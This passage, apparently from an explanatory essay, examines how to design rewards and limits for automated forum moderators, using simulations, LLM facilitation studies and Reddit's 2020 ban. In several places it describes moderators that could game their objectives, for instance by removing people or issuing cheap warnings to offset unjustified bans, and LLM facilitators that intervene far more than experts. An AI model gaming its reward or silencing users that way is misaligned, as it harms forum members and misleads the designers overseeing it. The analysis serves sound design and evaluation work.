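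Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the constraint is impossible to meet. That sign appears only if the moderator cannot remove people. If the moderator can only warn and suggest rewordings, λ will never stop growing at d = 0.5, and the designer will learn that the limit is unrealistic before anyone loses an account.

It also matters whether d limits total or average toxicity. If it limits the total, a forum that doubles in size without changing its tone will break the limit, and the moderator will start excluding people it used to allow. A limit on the average avoids this, but the moderator can meet it by removing whoever scores above average or by posting bland messages of its own.

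The designer can also reverse the problem and minimize harm while keeping participation above a floor. With a floor of nine messages, the moderator could ban one rude user and warn the other, for a harm of 1.43. But as long as removing somebody lowers harm, the moderator will remove as many people as the floor allows, even in a month when nobody has done anything serious.

Most of these limits apply to averages. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay under the limit, but they limited the average instead because a limit on each answer was too hard to train for. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that their method does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with a chosen level of confidence.

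A forum could stay well under its limit on average abuse while one member received nearly all of it. To prevent that, the designer would need a limit for each person or thread. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the general version of this problem in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. Every situation needs its own multiplier, and they use a neural network to estimate them all. Ordinary updates make training oscillate severely, so they added another penalty to steady it. Limits for whole groups are easier. Ramirez and colleagues mention earlier work that handled fairness across 100 subgroups, so it seems feasible to require that speakers of African American English lose no more of their messages than anyone else, if the forum can identify the group without intruding on people.

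### A simulated platform with several goals

The multiplier responds to accumulated violations, an approach engineers call integral control. Tessa and colleagues apply control methods directly to moderation in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100 time steps. They ran it ten times for each moderator, giving every moderator the same initial users and random events within a run.

At each step, every user may write a post, which has a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 and receives some engagement from others. The moderator picks one of five actions for each post. The table gives their average effects, which the researchers based on earlier studies of real platforms.

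| Action | Suitable for scores of | Post's counted harm, activity and engagement | Author's later harmfulness | Author's later activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0–0.2 | No change | No change | No change |
| Warning | 0.2–0.4 | No change | −10% | No change |
| Demotion | 0.4–0.6 | −75% | No change | No change |
| Removal | 0.6–0.8 | −100% | −20% | −20% |
| Ban | 0.8–1.0 | −100% | No change | −100% |

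The objective uses targets. For activity (the number of posts) and engagement, the target is the average level without moderation. For harm, it corresponds to an average score of 0.3 per post. The loss for each quantity is

w × ((actual − target) / target)²,

with a weight w of 1 for all three. The printed formula would also penalize harm below its target. But moderators that deleted tens of thousands of posts had a harm loss of .000, so the calculation apparently counted only harm above it.

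Another term measures proportionality, the match between the severity of an action and the severity of the violation. The penalty is zero if the post's score falls within the action's range in the table. Otherwise, it is the squared distance from the score to the nearest end of that range. For a post that scores 0.5, the penalty is 0.01 for removing the post and 0.09 for banning its author.

The penalty applies to leniency as well as severity. Ignoring a post that scores 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.49, the same as banning somebody for a post that scores 0.1. Tessa and colleagues also divide the total by the number of interventions, so 99 well-matched warnings reduce the penalty for that ban to 0.0049. A policy trained on this reward could learn to issue warnings to reduce the penalty for an occasional unjustified ban.

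They compared six moderators. One never acted. Fixed removal deleted every post that scored above 0.7, and adaptive removal raised or lowered that threshold as platform harm changed. Proportional rules always picked the action whose range contained the post's score.

The other two are controllers that take the whole platform into account. The predictive controller, MPC, estimates how each action would affect the loss now, at the next step and over the next 50 steps, then picks the best action for each post. The PID controller calculates how much correction the platform needs from the current loss, the accumulated loss and the latest change in loss. It then goes through the posts from most to least harmful, choosing actions that add up to that correction.

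These are the results under ordinary conditions. The total leaves out proportionality, and lower losses are better.

| Moderator | Actions per run | Harm | Activity | Engagement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0 | .462 | .000 | .000 | .462 |
| Fixed removal | 40,882 | .000 | .340 | .305 | .645 |
| Adaptive removal | 37,835 | .000 | .312 | .276 | .589 |
| Proportional rules | 46,819 | .000 | .154 | .161 | .315 |
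| MPC | 71,566 | .000 | .038 | .042 | .080 |
| PID | 55,516 | .007 | .025 | .029 | .061 |

Fixed removal met the harm target but lost so much activity and engagement that it did worse overall than no moderation. The controllers intervened more often than the other moderators but did far less damage, because they chose milder actions. MPC never banned anyone, and PID used bans only briefly at the start.

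Much of the gain came from having mild actions available. Proportional rules, which don't adjust to the state of the platform, had half the loss of fixed removal. Adaptive removal, which does adjust but can only delete posts, improved on fixed removal by less than a tenth.

In a second scenario, outside events made users temporarily more harmful, as a bitter election might.

| Moderator | Actions per run | Harm | Activity | Engagement | Total |
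|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0 | 1.296 | .000 | .028 | 1.324 |
| Fixed removal | 54,778 | .000 | .640 | .623 | 1.263 |
| Adaptive removal | 54,154 | .000 | .642 | .625 | 1.267 |
| Proportional rules | 60,548 | .000 | .622 | .619 | 1.241 |
| MPC | 116,312 | .000 | .453 | .455 | .908 |
| PID | 112,256 | .016 | .308 | .325 | .649 |

Proportional rules lost nearly all their advantage because more posts reached the range for bans and the bans outlasted the surge. The controllers relied mainly on removals. PID recovered best afterward, but its results varied widely between runs (95% confidence interval .580 to .717).

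Squared losses make the drop in participation look small. If the figures are averages over the time steps, as they appear to be, an activity loss of .025 corresponds to a typical shortfall of about 16%, and .308 to about 55%. So even the best moderator in the surge lost a large part of the platform's activity. Some of that loss comes from demoted posts, which each count as only a quarter of a post, rather than from people posting less.

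### What the comparison rests on

The controllers are planners and didn't learn a policy from rewards. They were given a model of how each action tends to affect people and how much those effects vary, and the simulation that tested them used the same effects. A real moderator would have to learn those effects by trying actions on people, so its advantage over simple rules would probably be smaller.

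Several assumptions also favor mild actions. In the simulation, a warning makes its recipient less harmful on average and never less active, so a planner can send thousands of them to reduce harm without reducing participation. The effects are also permanent and add up, so taken literally, ten warnings make anyone harmless and five removals silence a person as completely as a ban. The 10% figure for warnings comes from an experiment on Twitter. Its lead author describes the effect as temporary in a quote in NYU CSMaP's *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021). If warnings wear off, the controllers would have to repeat them, and real people may not tolerate weekly warnings as well as the simulated users did.

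In Tessa and colleagues' simulation, nobody responds to anybody else's tone. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* reports a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a message and that of its replies in a language-model simulation. If insults provoke insults, removing one early prevents others, and Tessa and colleagues' model underestimates the benefit of removal.

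The activity target creates a similar bias. It is the level of activity without moderation, and abuse never drives anyone away in the simulation, so only moderation can reduce participation. On a real forum, Ana might have stopped posting long before the moderator arrived, and a target based on the unmoderated forum would have her absence built in.

Another flaw in the engagement target is that the moderator loses reward when it reduces the attention that moderately abusive posts attract, because engagement in the model rises with harmfulness up to a point that differs between users.

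Counting activity and engagement separately also usually penalizes the moderator twice for a lost post. If the loss included activity but not engagement, fixed removal would score .340, which is better than the .462 for no moderation. Fixed removal would also do better with both terms included if the weight on harm were above about 1.4. So the finding that fixed removal is worse than no moderation depends on giving three overlapping quantities equal weight.

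The platform is also unusually hostile. An unmoderated harm loss of .462 implies that the average post scores about 0.5. On a friendlier platform, a rule that deletes posts above 0.7 would delete far fewer and reduce participation less.

In an appendix, Tessa and colleagues vary some of the settings, always under ordinary conditions. Both controllers had fairly stable losses until the harm target fell to an average score of 0.1, where they did much worse. Changing the weight on harm to 0.5 or 1.5 made little difference, especially for MPC. Oddly, the loss was highest with equal weights. They suggest that a clear priority makes conflicts between goals easier to settle.

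The weight on proportionality had more effect on how the controllers treated individuals. With a low weight, both often chose actions that didn't match the post. At weights of 1 and above, MPC mostly stayed within the suitable ranges, while PID still chose actions outside them.

Bans made up a substantial share of MPC's early actions when it looked zero or one step ahead, but largely disappeared when it looked 50 steps ahead. In the ten-person forum, a short horizon had instead discouraged bans, because the penalty for a ban came at once and the savings built up later. Here the benefit of a ban is immediate, while the number of lost posts grows over time. A designer therefore needs to work out which consequences arrive late before choosing a horizon. Most of MPC's improvement came within 15 steps, and PID did about as well with no lookahead.

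The appendix doesn't vary the effects of the actions, so it doesn't show whether the controllers would still do well if the effects of warnings faded after a week or if the controllers' estimates were wrong.

### Who chooses the numbers

Tessa and colleagues don't prescribe targets or weights, which they regard as a matter of values and context. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) similarly says that algorithms can lay out the range of possible trade-offs, but that how to measure whether a technical objective matches a policy goal is still an open question.

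Platforms shouldn't make the choice alone, because they profit from activity. A company can raise the weight on participation to protect free speech or to sell more advertising, and the moderator will behave the same way in either case. Current members are also a biased group, because abuse or moderation has already driven some people out.

These people can at least argue about a stated limit. Ramirez and colleagues point out that anyone can check a system against a stated limit, and that relaxing the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. Most members of Ben's forum could judge a rule that no more than one message in fifty should be abusive, or that 95 of every 100 people who posted last month should still be free to post, but few could judge a weight of 1.59.

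The limit needs a stable definition, though. If the forum defines it by a classifier's scores, a new version of the classifier can tighten or loosen the limit. Human ratings of a random sample of messages would be a better basis.

Before members vote on a limit, the designer can show them how many people would probably lose their accounts under each option. In the ten-person forum, nobody loses their account at a limit of 2.1, two people do at a limit of 1, and five do at 0.5. After seeing those numbers, members might prefer to tolerate more rudeness, or to find volunteers who are better than the software at calming the two rude users down.

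Not every goal needs a limit. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Avoiding mild sarcasm is probably a preference, since any sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable sarcasm would be arbitrary.

### Harms that should stay out of the trade

A limit on total or average harm handles threats badly. Suppose the forum has a limit of 2.1 and its harm is only 0.8. If someone posts a threat that scores 1.0, harm rises to 1.8, which is still within the limit because the other messages do so little harm. The threat also counts as one more message, so the moderator gains by leaving it up.

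With either weights or targets, enough activity can outweigh any single threat. Threats should therefore be left out of the sum and handled through a separate process, in which the moderator hides a likely threat at once and passes it to a person, without considering participation. This process still needs a probability threshold. A rule that no threat may ever stay up would treat a missed threat as infinitely bad, which would lower the threshold to zero and block everything. The process also needs people who respond quickly, as the Oversight Board's case of the threatened journalist showed.

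Individuals need similar protection from disproportionate sanctions. Tessa and colleagues penalized disproportionate actions without forbidding them, so that the moderator could occasionally choose an action that was too severe if it helped the platform enough. A person could therefore lose their account over a mild post because banning them improved the platform's averages. A designer can instead make bans unavailable for posts that score below 0.8, so that no other goal can override the rule.

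That protection depends on accurate scores. A politely worded threat that scores 0.2 would get at most a warning. Scoring posts one at a time also misses repetition. If somebody sends Ana fifty messages that each score 0.3, no single message justifies more than a warning, though together they are harassment. The measure of severity should therefore account for how a person has treated a particular target over time, and a human should make the final decision on any permanent ban.

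## Testing whether people became civil or merely silent

Even a carefully designed reward can go wrong, so the designer has to check how much of a drop in toxicity comes from people changing their tone and how much comes from people leaving. This requires some simple record-keeping.

In the ten-person forum from earlier, eight people have toxicity scores of 0.1, two have scores of 0.7, and everyone posts equally often. A month after moderation begins, one of the rude users has left and the other's score has fallen to 0.5. The average has dropped by about a third, from 0.220 to 0.144.

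### Splitting the fall

Let B be everybody's average before the moderator arrived, S the earlier average of the people who later stayed, and A the average of those same people afterward. Then

B − A = (B − S) + (S − A).

The first bracket is the composition effect, the part of the change that comes from people leaving. The second is the change in tone among those who stayed. The nine people who stayed averaged 1.5/9, or 0.167, before the moderator arrived. So about 0.053 of the total fall of 0.076 comes from one person leaving, and only 0.022 from the other becoming more civil.

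This calculation is simple only because everyone posts equally often. If the remaining rude user also halved his posting, the average per message would fall from 0.144 to 0.124, although each of his messages would be just as rude. To stop posting frequency from affecting the measure, the designer can average each person's messages first and then average across people. Newcomers also need separate treatment, because five polite ones at 0.1 would lower the average from 0.144 to 0.129 without anyone changing how they write.

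The composition effect can be zero even when people have left. If one rude user and four mild ones leave the original forum, the remaining five average exactly 0.22, the same as before. Both brackets are then zero, even though half the forum has gone.

The split also shows where the fall occurred but not what caused it. *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* reports that in its simulator, COSMOS, even the mildest simulated user became more toxic when grouped with the five most toxic ones. If people react the same way, one rude user's departure makes the others more civil, and the split counts that improvement as changed tone.

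Self-censorship is harder to spot. Suppose Ana stays but stops mentioning the parking and posts only about the bake sale. Her toxicity score falls and nobody has left, so the whole change goes into the second bracket. To detect self-censorship, the designer has to record what people write about as well as how they write.

### What to log

All of these numbers need a control group of similar threads or communities where the learned moderator takes no action and humans still handle threats. Without one, the designer can't separate the moderator's effect from a quiet summer or from people's tendency to calm down after their worst week.

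| What to log | Warning sign, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Messages per person, counting those who left as zero | Fall along with toxicity |
| Departures, such as people who posted last month but not this month | Rise, especially among people with low toxicity scores |
| Departures by dialect and viewpoint | One group leaves faster than equally civil members of other groups |
| Bans, mutes and removals as a share of all actions | Rise over time |
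| Successful appeals, and mistakes in a random sample of removals | Rise, or the sample contains many mistakes that appeals didn't correct |
| Meaning kept after suggested edits, as authors judge it | Falls |
| Toxicity under a second scorer and human raters | Falls much less than under the moderator's own scorer |

Suppression is clearest when toxicity falls along with the number of messages and active speakers, while the toxicity scores of the people who stay barely change. When tone improves, the scores of those who stay fall under both scorers, while departures and messages per person remain close to the control group's. A real forum will often show some of both patterns. Some departures are welcome, so someone has to check who left before deciding that the moderator failed.

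Even with a control group, uneven departures can distort the comparison. Suppose 100 people start in each group, and a few months later 95 still post in the control group but only 85 in the moderated one. Comparing the people who stayed is no longer fair, because the moderator may have driven out ten people who would have raised its group's average rudeness. One strict check is to drop the ten rudest of the 95 before comparing. If the moderated group is still more civil, departures alone can't explain the difference. The check is less reliable if the moderator also persuaded people like Ana to stay, because those who stayed in the two groups then differ in another way.

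A rise in departures is hardest to detect among small minorities. To detect a rise from 5% to 7%, with the difference at twice its standard error, the designer needs about 1,100 people in each of the two groups being compared. If speakers of African American English make up 5% of the members, each group needs about 22,000 people to include 1,100 of them. A small forum will never have that many members, so it has to ask people why they left and treat a handful of similar answers as a reason to investigate.

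### What simulated forums can measure

COSMOS runs two copies of a forum, one moderated and one not, with the same 30 language-model agents as users. The agents' demographic details come from a US social survey and their personalities from Reddit data. At each of 50 steps, every agent either starts a thread or replies to one. In the moderated copy, an agent whose message scores above 0.6 for toxicity on Perspective either receives a message from a moderator or moves closer to a ban. Both copies use the same random seeds, so their texts differ only when a moderation message, or an earlier message that has changed, alters what an agent reads.

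The experiment compared a generic message with personalized ones, which a language model wrote using the agent's profile and offending post. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Moderation | Total toxicity | Messages lost | Toxicity per remaining message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic message | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Personalized message, free choice of tone | −8% | 0% | −8% |
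| Personalized message, kind | −3% | 0% | −3% |
| Personalized message, authoritative | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Ban at the ninth violation | −6% | 4% | −2% |
| Ban at the fifth violation | −23% | 16% | −8% |
| Ban at the third violation | −40% | 32% | −12% |
| Ban at the second violation | −53% | 45% | −15% |

The strictest ban reduced total toxicity almost seven times as much as the best moderation message, but most of that advantage came from reducing the number of messages agents posted. The best personalized approach reduced toxicity per remaining message as much as banning agents at their fifth violation did, without losing any messages.

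Many of the lost messages were harmless. The paper reports a figure of 0.27 for healthy content lost under the strictest ban. If this is a share of all messages, as seems likely, three in five of the lost messages scored below the 0.6 threshold. The ban scored 0.55 at separating messages worth losing from the rest, and random guessing would score 0.5. Some of the loss comes from a rule of the simulation, though. If an agent picks a message to reply to but a ban has kept that message from appearing, the agent writes nothing. A real person would probably reply to something else.

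The evidence for personalized messages is weaker than it looks from the averages. The best version reduced toxicity in four of the five runs, but three of those reductions were significant only at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). The generic message increased toxicity in two runs. Personalization also relied on a complete personality profile of each agent, which a real forum doesn't have and probably shouldn't collect.

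The zero in the column for lost messages is an assumption. To save computing time, the researchers set the probability of doing nothing to zero, so no agent could fall silent after a warning. COSMOS can measure how much a ban removes, but not whether a moderator's message makes anyone stop talking.

### A reward list and moderators who won't stay quiet

*Scalable Evaluation of Online Moderation Strategies via Synthetic Simulations* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) tested moderators who speak in the thread. Language models played the users, some of them told to behave as trolls, and discussed provocative comments on subjects such as immigration and gay weddings. After each user's turn, the moderator could reply or stay silent. The first version of the study compared six set-ups: no moderator, minimal instructions, a list of general principles, two sets of guidelines for human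 moderators, and a "moderation game" inspired by reinforcement learning.

Under the scoring in the game's prompt, the moderator would earn 10 points for keeping the discussion civil without invoking its authority, and 15 for improving someone's behavior. It would lose 8 points if the discussion showed signs of toxicity, 10 for any reply, 10 for threatening a ban and 5 for banning someone.

Taken literally, this makes a ban cheaper than a question. Suppose a discussion has turned toxic, a ban would end the toxicity, and a reply has probability p of improving the user's behavior. The ban scores −5. The reply scores

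−10 + 15p − 8(1 − p) = 23p − 18,

which is better than −5 only if p is above 57%. If a ban also counts as a reply, it scores −15, and then a reply needs only a 13% chance of working. The prompt doesn't make clear which reading is correct, so a moderator trained on this list could learn to be patient or ruthless depending on how a programmer understood one line.

However, the study did not use reinforcement learning to train a model on the list, and it kept no actual score; the model only read the prompt. The game produced the lowest toxicity of the six set-ups, although most of the differences were small. Tsirmpas and colleagues also report better arguments, but that result is hard to interpret because they told the model rating the discussions to give the best arguments a 5, then labelled 1 as best in their chart captions.

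The moderators replied at almost every opportunity, even with a penalty of 10 points for each reply, and the simulated users tolerated this. Real people tend to get irritated when a moderator keeps interrupting, as Tsirmpas and colleagues acknowledge, and their irritation often makes a discussion more toxic.

A later, larger version of the study dropped the game and ran 720 discussions with six models. Without a facilitator, messages in the middle of a discussion averaged 0.184 on Perspective. The three kinds of facilitator lowered that average by 0.030 to 0.040. But detailed guidelines made no measurable difference, compared with minimal instructions, to how a user wrote immediately after the facilitator spoke. The facilitators still intervened almost constantly. Only one model intervened noticeably less often, and it was also poor at simulating toxic users.

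*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* shows how far this is from human practice. In the study, ten experts in computational social science judged several hundred excerpts of six comments each, deciding whether a facilitator should encourage good behavior, discourage bad behavior or do neither. Most experts preferred to do nothing in most cases. Six open language models chose to step in much more often. On 36 excerpts, no expert agreed with the models' majority choice. The most extreme disagreements were over calm exchanges of stories and opinions, which the experts considered neutral and the models seem to have treated as a chance to give praise.

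When the models were asked instead to predict when a professional facilitator had actually spoken, their results varied widely. One caught 99% of the interventions by predicting one nearly every time, while another caught only about 10%. A small trained classifier was less extreme, but only 40% of the interventions it predicted had happened. So a developer can't assume that a model will intervene as often on the forum as it did in one test, and should count how often it intervenes in each new setting.

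### Why simulated users hide suppression

Simulated users rarely stop talking, which is their most serious limitation for this test. In COSMOS, they can't stop. Tsirmpas and colleagues let their users stay silent by writing nothing, but found that the models were incapable of doing so. A moderator could therefore be condescending, repetitive or unfair to these users without appearing to silence any of them.

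Simulated users also vary less than real people. The toxicity scores in the later facilitation study had about the right average but included too few extreme cases. Suppression often affects people at the extremes, such as a member who is much angrier or much more easily frightened off than the rest. The same model also played both the users and the facilitator in each discussion, so they may have understood each other better than a model and a human user would.

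To test for suppression, a developer therefore needs simulated users who can leave. At every turn, each user could have a probability of posting and a probability of quitting, estimated from old forum records and affected by bans, warnings and insults. Language models can still write the messages. Before trusting the results, the developer should also test a moderator that is known to silence people, such as the one that mutes everyone, and a subtler one that nags mild speakers until they give up posting. If the test doesn't flag both, a good result for the real moderator is very little evidence that it isn't silencing people.

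### What happened after Reddit's mass ban

In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 communities for promoting hate. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular. The ban did not close these members' accounts, so the researchers could compare what they wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban.

Of the 16,540 users who had posted elsewhere beforehand, 2,577 (15.6%) never posted again during the study. Their median toxicity score had been 0.153, somewhat higher than the 0.137 of those who stayed. The median for those who stayed then fell 6.6%, to 0.128.

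Medians don't split as neatly as averages, but treating them as averages gives a rough idea. The fall would be about 0.0115, with 0.009 from changed tone and 0.0025 from the composition effect. So nearly four fifths of the fall looks like better manners, even though one person in six had left. The composition effect is small because the people who left weren't much ruder than those who stayed.

Meanwhile, the number of comments these users wrote elsewhere on Reddit fell 32%, from 8.2 million to 5.6 million. If the average toxicity of a comment also fell by 6.6%, their total toxicity fell by 37%. A moderator with a per-message penalty would have received a large reward for the ban, mostly for comments that people no longer wrote.

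Departures also varied by community, which the overall figure of 15.6% doesn't reflect. About 10% of the members of r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing community, left Reddit, compared with 24% for the pro-Trump r/The_Donald and 32% for r/GenderCritical. These differences alone don't show that Reddit treated any viewpoint unfairly, because some groups may have had another site to go to.

Cima and colleagues report that about 5% of those who stayed, some 700 people, raised their average toxicity score by more than 0.1. An increase of 0.1 is over 70% of the typical user's earlier score, though not necessarily of these people's own. Among people whose scores changed by more than 0.25, increases greatly outweighed decreases in 11 communities. The researchers interpret this as resentment.

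Some of that imbalance arises because scores can't go below zero. A person who starts at 0.137 can't fall by 0.25 but can easily rise by that much. People who wrote only a few comments after the ban would also have unstable averages. Resentment could plausibly explain some of the increases, but showing how many would require a comparison group.

The other figures have the same problem. The researchers chose people who had posted in a banned community every month from December to March, and any group chosen for being active will become less active later. The months after the ban also included a US presidential election. Difference-in-differences can account for such shifts by subtracting the change in a comparison group. If the figure for similar users who had never joined a banned community fell from 0.137 to 0.133 over the same months, the ban's effect would be 0.009 − 0.004, or 0.005. This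 assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Cima and colleagues recommend the method for this kind of question, but warn that suitable comparison communities are hard to find.

People who leave a community may stay active elsewhere online. Cima and colleagues describe earlier work on two Reddit bans, after which many users left and those who stayed used less hate speech. But a considerable share moved to other parts of Reddit and posted twice as much there. In another study, of banned communities that moved to new sites, activity fell but some users became more toxic and more radical. A forum that checked only its own logs would count all of these people as departures.

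### Randomized evidence from live platforms

Random assignment removes most of these doubts, but few published trials come close to testing a learned moderator. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts led people to spend less time on social media. That could be a loss for the platform without being suppression, since people may read less and still feel free to speak. The chatbots in *Taming Toxic Talk* had no clear effect on tone or on how much people posted.

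Warnings before posting have a better record. Katsaros and colleagues ran a randomized test on Twitter that showed a warning to some people about to post a toxic tweet. According to Cima and colleagues, the warnings reduced the number of toxic tweets overall, though a small minority of people edited their tweets to make them worse. A test of whether the warnings silenced people would also have to count abandoned drafts.

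### How even-handed removal can silence a minority

A small model of Ben's forum shows how a moderator may discourage civil people even when its scorer makes no mistakes and treats every viewpoint alike.

Suppose a fifth of the members oppose the cycle lane, and one message in five is toxic, regardless of which side wrote it. The moderator removes exactly the toxic messages. An opponent such as Ana looks at the last ten messages and speaks only if she sees at least one from her side. Without the moderator, the chance that she sees none is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. With the moderator, each of the ten has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of being a visible message from an ally, so the chance that she sees none rises to 0.84¹⁰, or 17%. For a supporter of the lane, the chance is practically zero either way.

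Each opponent who stays silent makes the next one less likely to see an ally, and therefore more likely to stay silent too. If all members follow Ana's rule, the share of opponents who stay silent settles at about 14% without the moderator and 27% with it. The additional silent opponents include civil people who would never have broken a rule. Checking the moderator's accuracy or its removal rates would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy is perfect and its removal rates are the same for both sides.

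A different assumption reverses the result. Suppose Ana doesn't need allies but stays quiet if she sees even one toxic message from the other side. She would see such a message 83% of the time without a moderator and never with a moderator, so removing toxic messages would keep the minority from going silent. Real people probably respond to both support and hostility, so a designer can't tell in advance whether a neutral rule will help or harm a minority. The direct test is to count acceptable messages from each side in the moderated and control groups.

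One possible remedy is for the forum to fill the gaps so that Ana always sees ten messages. In the model, this would return her chance of finding no ally to 11%, at least before anyone else fell silent. Rewording toxic messages also helps, because a message that loses its insult but keeps its point still shows her that somebody agrees with her.

### Releasing a moderator in stages

No single test covers everything, so it makes sense to give a new moderator more power only as it passes each one.

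The easiest test to run is an offline replay, in which the moderator reads old threads and records what it would have done. This shows how often it would have banned people, whether it would have acted more often against speakers of one dialect, and how its choices compare with those of human moderators. The replay can't show how people would have reacted.

If the old moderators sometimes chose differently in similar cases, the developer can estimate more. Suppose they warned the author in 20 of 100 similar threads and did nothing in the other 80. In 12 of the warned threads and 40 of the others, everybody went on talking civilly. A new policy would warn in 60% of such cases. Each warned thread therefore counts three times as much as before and each of the others half as much, which gives an estimated success rate of

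(12 × 3 + 40 × 0.5)/100 = 56%,

up from 52%. This is only valid if the threads really were similar. If the old moderators saved their warnings for the worst quarrels, the estimate will undervalue warnings. It also gives no estimate at all for something they never tried, such as muting a whole thread.

The next test is a simulation in which users can quit. This is a good way to find out whether the moderator acts only after a quarrel starts, or bans users more readily than it asks them questions. Simulated people differ so much from real ones that a good result should only allow the next stage, but a bad result should still stop the release.

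In the third stage, the AI moderator only advises human moderators. The developer should hide its advice in a random share of cases. Otherwise, people may agree with the AI out of habit, and high agreement will look like evidence that the AI is right. This stage also shows how often the AI recommends speaking when experienced moderators would leave people alone.

After that, the moderator can take actions that people can undo, such as holding a message for review, demoting it for an hour or muting somebody until the evening, but it still cannot ban anyone. Undoing an action only helps if it happens in time. If a reviewer restores Ana's comment two days later, after the council has voted on the parking, she has effectively been silenced. The developer should log how long each correction takes and whether the person affected posts again.

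A randomized trial makes sense only after that. It should usually assign whole communities, because people in the same thread affect one another. If the moderator mutes Ben, Ana's experience changes even if she is in the control group. But members of a community also resemble each other, so each additional member adds less information. With 50 people per community and a correlation of 0.05 between members, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.05, or about 3.5, times as many people as one that assigns individuals. That raises the 1,100 people per group in the earlier calculation to about 3,900, or 78 communities.

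The team should write down its stopping rules before the trial begins. It might stop the trial if the share of members who leave exceeds the control group's by two percentage points, if the moderator removes many more acceptable messages from one dialect or viewpoint than from the others, or if more than one in ten sampled removals are wrong. The right numbers depend on the community, and its members should have a say in them.

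Checking every week raises the risk of a false alarm. Twelve independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Weekly checks on the same growing data overlap, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%. The usual solution is to require stronger evidence at each check. For signs of suppression, it may be better to accept some false alarms, because pausing the software for a week does less harm than driving people out for three months. The team should reserve the stricter standard for declaring success.

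The person who can stop the trial shouldn't have a bonus that depends on lower toxicity. If the trial is stopped, the team needs a way to restore messages and accounts and to contact people who have left. If it succeeds, keeping a small control group afterward will help, because some people leave months after the warning that made them feel unwelcome, and a later update to the scorer or the language model can change how the moderator behaves.
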